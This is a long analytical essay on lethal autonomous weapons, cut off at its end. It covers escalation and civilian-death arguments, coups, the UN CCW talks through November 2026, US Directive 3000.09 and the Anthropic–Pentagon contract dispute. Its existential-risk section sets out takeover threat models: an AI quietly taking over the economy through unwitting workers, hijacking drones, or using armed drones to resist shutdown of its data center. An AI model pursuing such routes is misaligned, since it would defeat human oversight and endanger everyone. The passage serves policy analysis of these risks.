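Bogosian gives some reasons why autonomous weapons might lower the risk of escalation. A country can accept money for a destroyed machine but not for dead soldiers, so a clash between machines may be easier to settle. Fast automatic defenses may also discourage surprise attacks. He compares an accidental battle between machines to a "flash crash", in which trading software makes share prices fall suddenly, usually without causing a recession. Still, in his 2019 essay he expected escalation problems to get somewhat worse overall. He also asks how the weapons can be dangerous if their users see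 them as free of risk. They could be dangerous anyway, since a government may misjudge the danger, or use the weapons safely against a weak country and later against a strong one.

This argument also gives limited support to a ban on anti-personnel weapons, because the battles Aguirre fears most are between machines that are mostly anti-materiel. Countries could ban all these weapons and still have fast autonomous aircraft, ships and missile defenses facing each other across a tense border. His further rules for legal weapons would have to prevent that, so the calculation mainly supports those rules.

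### Deaths and responsibility in ordinary wars

Nuclear war aside, the effect of autonomous weapons on total deaths depends on what share of war victims are civilians. In a 2019 essay, Bogosian imagines that machines replace all soldiers on both sides and each war kills as many civilians as before. If half the dead in a typical war are civilians, total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as frequent. If three-quarters are civilians, the frequency of wars would need to rise by more than a third. He considers either increase unlikely.

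Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to make wars more frequent, because voters tolerate a war more easily when few people on their own side die. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the weapons would harm no more civilians than human soldiers do. A strong country could invade weaker ones with little political opposition at home, and the victims might turn to terrorism and assassination because they could no longer inflict losses on the battlefield. Small clashes between equally strong countries would start more easily and might grow. Neither they nor Bogosian estimate how much more often countries would fight, so his test can't settle the matter.

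Bogosian also objects that the same reasoning would condemn body armor, and that remotely piloted vehicles protect soldiers just as well. Aguirre similarly concedes that piloted microdrones would give the United States most of the same advantages even if a treaty banned autonomous ones. An anti-personnel ban would therefore do little to stop countries from replacing soldiers with remotely piloted weapons and avoiding the political backlash from losing troops.

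Bogosian argues that autonomous weapons will be able to tell enemy soldiers from civilians. No army will buy a weapon that attacks its own troops, he says, and a machine that can tell friendly uniforms from enemy ones can also tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes. This is too optimistic, because an army can protect its own troops with transponders or by keeping them out of the area, and neither helps civilians. Some fighters also wear no uniform, and surrendering soldiers still wear theirs. Bogosian's other points are stronger. He argues that machines don't panic or take revenge, and that engineers can correct the same fault in all of them at once.

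Some opponents care less about the numbers than about who decides to kill. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), with 5,218 signatures, states that people should never delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. Bogosian answers that soldiers rarely make such decisions in the way philosophers imagine. In an artillery attack, an observer requests fire at certain coordinates, a fire direction center checks them for civilians and friendly troops, and the gun crew carries out the order, but nobody weighs the morality of the whole act. When something goes wrong, the blame often falls on a commander with bad procedures. Bogosian thinks commanders or engineers could be blamed in the same way for a machine's mistake.

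His example shows that responsibility in armies is already spread over many people, but those people check a particular place before anyone fires at it. An autonomous weapon may choose its target hours after the last human check, so a commander could follow every procedure without considering the people it kills.

### Whether the weapons matter for existential risk

Some people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity consider autonomous weapons a distraction. They argue that an AI may cause a terrible disaster but not human extinction if its operators can stop it, and that it could obtain weapons by itself if they can't. Giving an AI weapons would therefore never decide whether humanity survives. Bogosian similarly argues that a superintelligent system could instead use hacking, manipulation or biotechnology, or build its own robots.

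They add that weapons may not be the best way for an AI to gain power. Humans have driven many species to extinction mainly by taking their habitat rather than by deliberately killing them. An AI could earn money, pay people to work for it and gradually take over the economy without its workers ever realizing what they were helping to do. Firing nuclear missiles, by contrast, would warn everyone and might leave survivors who would shut the AI down.

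Supporters of limits reply that the limits would give people more time to respond to weaker AI systems. An economic takeover would take months or years, and banks or governments might notice it in that time, while an AI in control of existing weapons could destroy cities in a day. An AI that had to build its own weapons would need factories and suppliers, which somebody might discover. People can also learn from a failure if it isn't too destructive.

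Whether operators can stop an AI depends partly on what it controls when they try, so AIs don't divide neatly into those that can be stopped and those that can't. A moderately capable AI with thousands of armed drones could defend its data center for longer than the same AI without them. Limits on such weapons could therefore help people shut down an AI like this, but they probably wouldn't help against a superintelligence that can manufacture whatever it needs.

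But an anti-personnel ban would be a poor way to impose those limits. An AI could hijack remotely piloted drones, which Bogosian expects to be easier to hack than autonomous ones because they depend on a channel for outside orders. To guard against a rogue AI, an army would need to secure that channel and keep powerful general models away from the controls. Simmons-Edler and colleagues similarly ask researchers to resist the use of large pretrained models in weapons, though their reason is that such models would make it easier to fight without humans present.

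### Soldiers who can refuse a coup

Armies also protect or remove governments at home. A ruler who wants to stay in power illegally needs thousands of soldiers and police to follow orders, and they may refuse. Bogosian cites Sudan and Armenia, where members of the military broke with the government during the revolutions that began in 2018, and Bolivia, where the police and the military made President Evo Morales step down in 2019. Machines built to obey would remove that check. He concluded in 2019 that people worried about AI weapons should pay less attention to accidents and more to who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle.

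Work on coups from 2025 considers AI more broadly. A small group could use AI systems in place of the officers, officials and soldiers whose help a coup has always required. The group would have to trust those systems to seize power, and would have few loyal humans to control them. A coup by people could therefore also make it easier for an AI with goals of its own to take over.

One reader of Aguirre's post worried that a dictatorship that no longer needed popular support might last indefinitely and become an existential catastrophe in itself. Aguirre had treated stability mostly as a benefit, though he left open whether autonomous weapons would make repressive states more or less stable.

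Bogosian also sees effects in the other direction. An automated army might have fewer people to put down a revolt, since an automatic air-defense gun can't leave its post to guard a palace gate as a gun crew can. Using machines against a population may also provoke more resistance, and rebels could obtain machines of their own. He regards the overall effect as uncertain, with some chance of a severe dictatorship. These objections are weaker for anti-personnel weapons, which a ruler could use directly against crowds.

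He suggests programming the weapons never to attack their own country's citizens. Aguirre's post describes a problem that applies here. A weapon that can disobey an illegal order might also disobey a legal one, while a weapon that always obeys removes an existing barrier to atrocities. A simple restriction, such as refusing to fire inside the country's borders, would not require the machine to judge the law. But it would rule out defense against an invasion, and whoever controlled the software could delete it. The restriction would therefore need rules dividing control of the software among several people or institutions.

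An international ban would help prevent a coup only if it covered police and domestic forces, which a treaty about warfare might not. A ruler planning a coup might also ignore the ban. Still, it could keep him from having the weapons ready, since he would have to violate it first to build or buy them.

### Limits short of a ban

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prefer a full ban on weapons that make a lethal decision without direct human involvement at the moment of firing. They believe it is probably too late for one, because the major powers have already committed to autonomous weapons. Their main alternative is to forbid armies from using these weapons unless a substantial number of their own soldiers are also on the battlefield.

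This would preserve the political deterrent to war and so answer Bogosian's point about remotely piloted vehicles. But governments would have to endanger soldiers whom machines could replace, partly so that their deaths would discourage war. Bogosian calls that logic "a little bit gross" but takes it seriously. Few governments are likely to accept this requirement in a war they think they have to win.

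In their other, less demanding recommendations, Simmons-Edler and colleagues ask states to agree on levels of autonomy and decide which are acceptable, report what their weapons did in combat, and let independent observers into command centers. They oppose restricting AI research or ordinary hardware, since the necessary methods and chips are already widespread. They also concede that fully autonomous weapons might become necessary for deterrence if an aggressive power built some that nobody could otherwise counter.

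Ruhl (2022) gives donors similar advice in *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for Founders Pledge. He considers a treaty ban the most popular solution but not the most practical one. He wants donors to concentrate on great-power war and nuclear stability, and on the few countries most likely to build the weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two of them. The talks would aim at "confidence-building measures", which make accidents and misunderstandings less likely without prohibiting a weapon. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to the think tank CNAS to study one such measure, an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" based on Cold War experience.

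An agreement of this kind would deal with clashes between machines, which an anti-personnel ban leaves out, but would do nothing about cheap mass killing or coups. Founders Pledge cites one success. After talks between American and Chinese experts that it had helped to fund, President Biden and Xi Jinping resolved to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The timing alone doesn't show that the talks caused the decision. This promise was also easier to make than a commitment to Aguirre's ban would be, since neither government had much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war.

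Bogosian, too, prefers direct work on a treaty to a public campaign against "killer robots". He fears that such campaigns weaken democracies, where engineers can refuse military work, while China and Russia carry on. When Google's employees protested in 2018 against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage, the company gave up the contract. Aguirre replies that countries must regard a weapon as wrong before they will agree to give it up, and that a treaty would bind everyone. His reply depends on getting the treaty, because Bogosian's fear would be justified if the campaign succeeded only in democracies.

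## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments would have to agree on the kind of treaty Aguirre wants, and they have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. The convention is a framework to which its parties add protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The laser protocol dates from 1995, before blinding lasers were widely used, and supporters of new rules want something similar for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the parties agreed to write an "instrument" within two years, but did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

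### Twelve years of talks

Governments began the talks with three informal meetings of experts, one a year from 2014 to 2016. In 2016 they set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, none of which bans a weapon. They include that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

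The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a sentence. In 2023 the delegates were still going through their draft report at one or two in the morning, asking whether everyone could accept each passage. By the end they had deleted almost everything, Pakistan's delegate recalled in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript.

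Later that year the parties gave the group the more specific task of agreeing on "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024, and governments revised it over the rest of the three-year mandate. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, just over 40 states wanted to negotiate a treaty or other instrument based on the draft when the March 2026 session opened, and more than 70 did by the end of the week. The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026.

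### The agreed definition

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results, without intervention by its operator. The wording changed several times. In November 2024, the draft covered systems that "identify and/or select" a target and attack it (Congressional Research Service, 2025), whereas a weapon must now be able to do all three. The December 2025 draft also included weapons that only injure people or damage objects, but the final version refers to loss of life.

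In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding of the definition in a session whose transcript the United Nations has published. Whether a weapon meets the definition depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A gun built to shoot down missiles would therefore count if it could also kill people without an operator's intervention.

He also explained an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". It applies only if the people planning the attack chose the group themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they only give the weapon a category, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which tanks to attack, the exception doesn't apply.

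The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, gives the example of a missile that can recognize tanks by itself. If a soldier picks a tank and fires the missile at it, the American military calls the weapon semi-autonomous. If he sends the same missile to circle over an area and attack any tank it finds, the military calls it autonomous. The group's exception makes a similar distinction, but it is not obvious how that fits with a definition based on capability, since the missile has the same capabilities in both cases.

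*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, raises another difficulty, which is how broadly the definition could be read. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which left out equipment that a weapon can work without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The final text says only that the components operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire. Read literally, the definition could cover all of them, and governments might then have to give ordinary sensors the legal review that international law requires for new weapons. Sari doubts In den Bosch's statement that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

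### The human control standard

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in earlier drafts. It argued that the term was new, that humanitarian law does not require it, and that governments interpret it differently. It wanted the group to explain existing legal duties in detail instead. In March 2026 the American delegation refused to accept "human control" at all and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which many others rejected as too weak.

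The final text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with the law. The word "human" now describes only the judgment, which probably helped the United States accept the phrase. Italy's delegate said people can exercise the control directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. One government could therefore argue that a commander meets the standard by setting the area, time and type of target in advance, and another could insist on much closer supervision.

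### What the text prohibits and regulates

The agreed elements have two tiers, one for prohibitions and one for rules on the weapons that remain legal. The prohibitions mostly repeat existing law, which already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. For legal weapons, the text includes:

- legal reviews;
- steps to reduce risks, including bias, at various stages of a weapon's life;
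- enough understanding of the weapon to anticipate its effects in different circumstances;
- measures to keep people responsible for what it does.

The draft of June 2026 had gone further than the final text. A week after the report's adoption, delegates at a preparatory meeting described what had been removed. Their remarks are recorded in another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The final text no longer says that weapons must be reliable and predictable, or that investigators must be able to trace what happened in an attack. The group also dropped the role of ethics, new legal reviews after a weapon has been modified, and a requirement that a person authorize important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced some of the fundamental changes at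 the last minute.

The requirement to authorize changes may be the most serious loss. A commander's judgment about an attack covers only the targets he approved, so it doesn't cover the attack that takes place if the weapon can add to its own list of targets during the mission. The United States and France want to keep working on the review of modified weapons, and France also mentioned limits on changes that a weapon makes to its own mission.

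The Red Cross has proposed stricter rules for years. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons because a user who can't foresee a weapon's effects can't judge whether an attack is legal. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it is illegal to attack soldiers who surrender or are badly wounded, and a sensor may fail to distinguish them from other soldiers. ICRC (2026), a working paper for the group's last session, lists what the Red Cross would add to the draft. The table compares the Red Cross's position with the final text.

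| Subject | Agreed elements | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | No specific ban | Ban |
| Weapons that target people | No specific ban | Ban |
| Other autonomous weapons | Legal reviews, risk reduction, control and human judgment | Use only against objects that are military by nature, with limits on area, duration and scale |
| Legal force | None | Binding protocol |

The Red Cross said the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support during the talks, but not consensus. It called the report "a missed opportunity" because the report restates general principles without setting out what developers and users should do. Still, it considered the text a good enough basis for starting treaty negotiations.

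### Why some governments resist a treaty

At the preparatory meeting, many delegations asked for a mandate to negotiate. Several military powers did not:

| Country | What its delegation asked for | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Further discussion in the expert group | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| United States | A mandate of several years, with more meetings and technical subgroups | Governments still need to work out in detail how existing law applies |
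| India | Enough time for more deliberation, and exchanges about national practice | Countries face different threats, and rules should not stigmatize new technology or impede legitimate research |
| Israel | More discussion under the CCW | The agreed text does not settle what kind of instrument should follow |
| China | A mandate that every party can accept | None, though it supports the "continuous development of rules" |

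Only Russia rejected new restrictions outright at the meeting. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) cites Lex International, a group that funds work on the issue, as naming the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations. India's and Israel's statements fit that description, but neither country ruled out a treaty. China's statement was so short and general that it was consistent with almost any outcome.

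The opponents mainly argue that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. A commander who launches a weapon without being able to direct it at a military target breaks the law today, whether or not a computer chooses the target. The United States fears that a separate standard of human control might even weaken the law if governments agreed on the words but not on their meaning. This concern has some merit, since Italy and Türkiye were already interpreting "control" in their own ways within days of the agreement.

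Supporters reply that the law places duties on states and people, not machines, which may leave gaps in accountability. In den Bosch described this disagreement to Reuters in March, according to ThePrint. Belgium's delegate added that commanders want a clear framework because courts may hold them accountable if a weapon goes wrong, and that manufacturers want to know their legal risks. The Russian approach, which lets each state decide what control means, would give neither group much guidance. A statement that the law applies also gives an officer no limits on how large an area a weapon may search and for how long.

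Opponents have also said that nobody can regulate a weapon without defining it. The September agreement weakens this objection, but the problems with networks and capability remain. A careless ban could also cover useful defenses. The United States has said that its own definition includes ship defenses such as Aegis and Phalanx, whose use has not been controversial. The Red Cross proposal avoids most of this difficulty, because an incoming missile is military by nature.

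Another argument is that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths if machines make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. This would be hard to discover once the weapons were illegal. Russia says autonomous weapons have great advantages and can reduce the harm done in war. The United States (2020) distinguishes three uses of autonomy: more accurately hitting a target that a commander has chosen, helping the commander decide what to attack, and attacking targets the commander did not know about when activating the weapon.

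The argument is strongest when a person has already chosen the target, but those attacks appear to fall under the exception in the agreed definition, and software that only gives advice isn't an autonomous weapon. A treaty would therefore mostly affect weapons that find their own targets. These might also be more careful than soldiers, but there is much less reason to assume so, because they must recognize a lawful target as well as hit it.

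Finally, a government may fear that its enemies will ignore the rules. India's remark about different security realities points to this concern, which matters more to a country with a hostile neighbor than to New Zealand. Yet Ukraine, which uses drones to fight a much larger army, supported or was willing to accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

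The parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from November 16. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted a mandate to negotiate one within a year. In October, a resolution calling for negotiations had received 163 votes in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

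The vote showed broad political support, but it could not bind the conference. The General Assembly has 193 members and the CCW has 128 parties, so some of the 163 could not take part in the decision in Geneva. Voting for an instrument is also easier than accepting a binding one. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favor of a binding instrument in August. LB.ua, citing *The Guardian*, reports that more than 100 supported a treaty at the conference.

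Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and *The Guardian* reported that Russia dragged out the talks. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the arms producers whose opposition weakened the result.

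The talks ran through the last night and ended early on Saturday, November 21. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties instead settled on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. (Yeni Şafak, relying on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the word as "develop".) The expert group will write the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

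Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to A News. The Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument at once, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

The new mandate goes further than the old one, which required only elements of an instrument, but otherwise it is close to what the opponents wanted. In September the United States had asked for several years and India for enough time, while the campaigners had asked for one year. The group still works by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a binding text in 2028 as they did in 2026. Unless one of them changes its mind, the most likely results are a voluntary document or another extension.

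### Ways around the consensus rule

Consensus keeps the countries with the most advanced weapons in the talks, and a rule they accept is likely to matter more than one they had no part in. The Republic of Korea wants all the major states involved for this reason. Singapore's delegate said that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out. South Africa supports negotiations but warned that moving them outside the CCW could deepen the divisions. Consensus also limits the text to what the most reluctant government will accept, as the cuts in September showed.

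Supporters could first try Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a protocol and requires the UN secretary-general to call a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts that majority at 65, and 66 parties had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. But some of them might not support a procedure meant to get around the United States and Russia. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so one country might still be able to block the result.

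The General Assembly can adopt a treaty without consensus. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within a week.

Governments have also negotiated weapons treaties outside the UN's forums. After a CCW conference in 1996 agreed only on partial restrictions on landmines, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. After the CCW failed in 2006 to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, Norway started a similar process that led to a treaty in 2008. More than 160 countries joined the ban on mines and more than 110 the ban on cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia, China,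 India and Israel joined neither.

Both treaties still achieved a lot. Their members destroyed more than 50 million stored mines and, by the end of 2023, all the cluster munitions they had declared. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended. The United States also barely used such mines for more than 30 years. It had begun to restrict exports before the treaty, so the ban doesn't fully explain its restraint, but the stigma probably influenced countries that never signed.

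The war in Ukraine has shown the limits of this approach. Russia has used both weapons there on a large scale, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbors of Russia, then left the mine ban, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. Countries kept to the bans while the weapons seemed unnecessary, but some withdrew when they expected to need them.

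A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would probably face this problem sooner. Mines were an old weapon that mattered less and less to most armies when governments banned them, while autonomous weapons are becoming more valuable. Such a treaty would do little to prevent what Aguirre fears, fast machines fighting each other across a tense border, since the countries most likely to fight this way would not have joined. It could do more about cheap weapons that target people. If 130 countries made it a crime to build, sell or own them, smaller states and armed groups would have fewer suppliers, and companies in member countries might stop selling parts to arms makers elsewhere.

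The comparison with mines also makes compliance with rules on autonomous weapons look more likely than it is. Observers could watch members of the mine treaty destroy their stockpiles of mines, but a piloted drone may differ from an autonomous one only by a software update.

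## National rules and company limits on autonomous weapons

Governments have until 2028 to write the UN instrument, which may be voluntary. In the meantime, countries can set rules for their own forces, and companies can refuse to sell AI for certain uses. The United States opposes a binding treaty but has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. In 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over two contract terms, one of them about autonomous weapons.

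### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets rules for how the American military designs, tests and approves autonomous weapons, but does not ban them. It replaced the 2012 version, and a department official called the new text "a clarification, not a major change".

Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't explain which levels are appropriate, as the Arms Control Association points out. It also doesn't require a person to approve each attack, since the judgment can come earlier, when a commander plans the mission. The phrase dates from 2012 and has been central to the American position at the UN, according to CNAS (2023).

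A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for instructions. Operators need clear information about what the system is doing and a clear way to deactivate its functions. The military must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behavior. It must also test any later changes to the weapon.

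A Pentagon directive requires lawyers to review every weapon the US military buys or modifies. The UN group dropped new legal reviews of modified weapons from its text in September 2026, so on this point the directive is stricter than what governments agreed in Geneva. However, it calls only for the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving its mission.

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military puts it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The table applies these rules to some examples.

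| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Missile fired at a tank that a soldier picked | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | No |
| Supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed ship against drones | No |
| System that disables equipment without lethal or physical force | No |
| Munition that circles over an area and attacks any tank it finds | Yes |
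| Drone that searches for people and attacks them | Yes |

The directive exempts autonomous weapons from senior review only if they target objects, so the senior officials must review any autonomous weapon meant to attack people. This requirement is the closest the directive comes to the ban Aguirre wants, but the officials can approve such weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, though the testing duties would still apply.

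The directive leaves out mines and cyberweapons. It binds only the Department of Defense, so it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to the police, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes. Human Rights Watch (2023) also criticizes the provision on foreign sales, because the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country.

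Only Defense Department officials review the autonomous weapons that the department wants to use. Congress has added some oversight. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to report any change to its directive on autonomous weapons within 30 days, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither act limits what the department may approve, and the department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

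### Promises between governments

The United States has also asked other countries to adopt similar practices. In February 2023 it published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

These states promise to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and train personnel not to trust the systems too readily. They also promise to test each system for the well-defined uses it is meant for and to be able to shut it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't ban any weapons.

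It asks governments to publish appropriate information about how they carry out these measures but doesn't provide for inspections. Outsiders can check whether a country has a procedure for legal reviews, for example by reading the American directive, but not how carefully officials applied that procedure to a secret weapon.

The February version also called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped this.

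The promise of human control that Biden and Xi made in Lima on November 16, 2024, is narrower than the deleted passage because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could still analyze radar data and warn of an attack, and a president could keep the promise yet launch because of a false warning. Their statement also set up no way to check compliance. Inspectors would have to examine the software that controls nuclear forces, which neither country is likely to allow. Each government could explain its launch procedures to the other or describe them in published doctrine, and spies might notice a major change, but none of this would prove that neither country has an automatic launch system.

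### How AI companies' terms have changed

Some large AI companies have loosened their limits on military work. Google published principles in 2018 that ruled out building AI for weapons, after its employees protested against the Pentagon's drone footage project. It dropped that pledge in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms in January 2024 but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons.

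Anthropic has sold to the military with fewer restrictions than it places on other customers. American defense and intelligence agencies have used its model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, the terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

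### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

The Pentagon's wording would allow much more, because American law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. If senior officials approved one under Directive 3000.09 and commanders followed the law of war, running it with Claude would normally be a lawful use.

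Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for them, given the consequences a mistake might have. In a statement quoted by Built In, the company said that using current models in fully autonomous weapons would endanger American troops and civilians. This argument would weaken as models became more reliable, so it doesn't support a permanent ban. Anthropic also said that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned only broad types of use.

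The Pentagon's main reason was that a private company should not restrict what the military may lawfully do. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had expected officers to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Before the blacklisting, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

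The two sides may have disagreed less about the weapons themselves. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But "human involvement" is as vague as the directive's "human judgment", and a spokesman's statement doesn't bind the department as a contract would.

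Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

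Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on March 3. The following day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

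### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
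| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| State in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, request for a rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, and had done so without first giving the company a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic was not the kind of saboteur that Section 3252 covers. The government's only explanation was a four-page memo, written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, which described the company as "increasingly hostile" in the press. Before the dispute became public, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance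 and, according to the company, had only praised Claude's performance.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority read the other law more broadly. That law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that manipulation requires no bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the majority's concern that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product.

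Both rulings could be right as legal interpretations, because they concern different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the appeals court did not dispute the finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. But the courts disagree about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin concluded that the reason was the company's public statements. Lin's account better explains why Hegseth barred contractors from doing even civilian business with Anthropic, since that business had nothing to do with whether Claude would work in a weapon.

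The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but the California injunction still blocks the wider measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Pentagon had planned to stop using Anthropic's products by September 30. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

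### What a supplier can enforce

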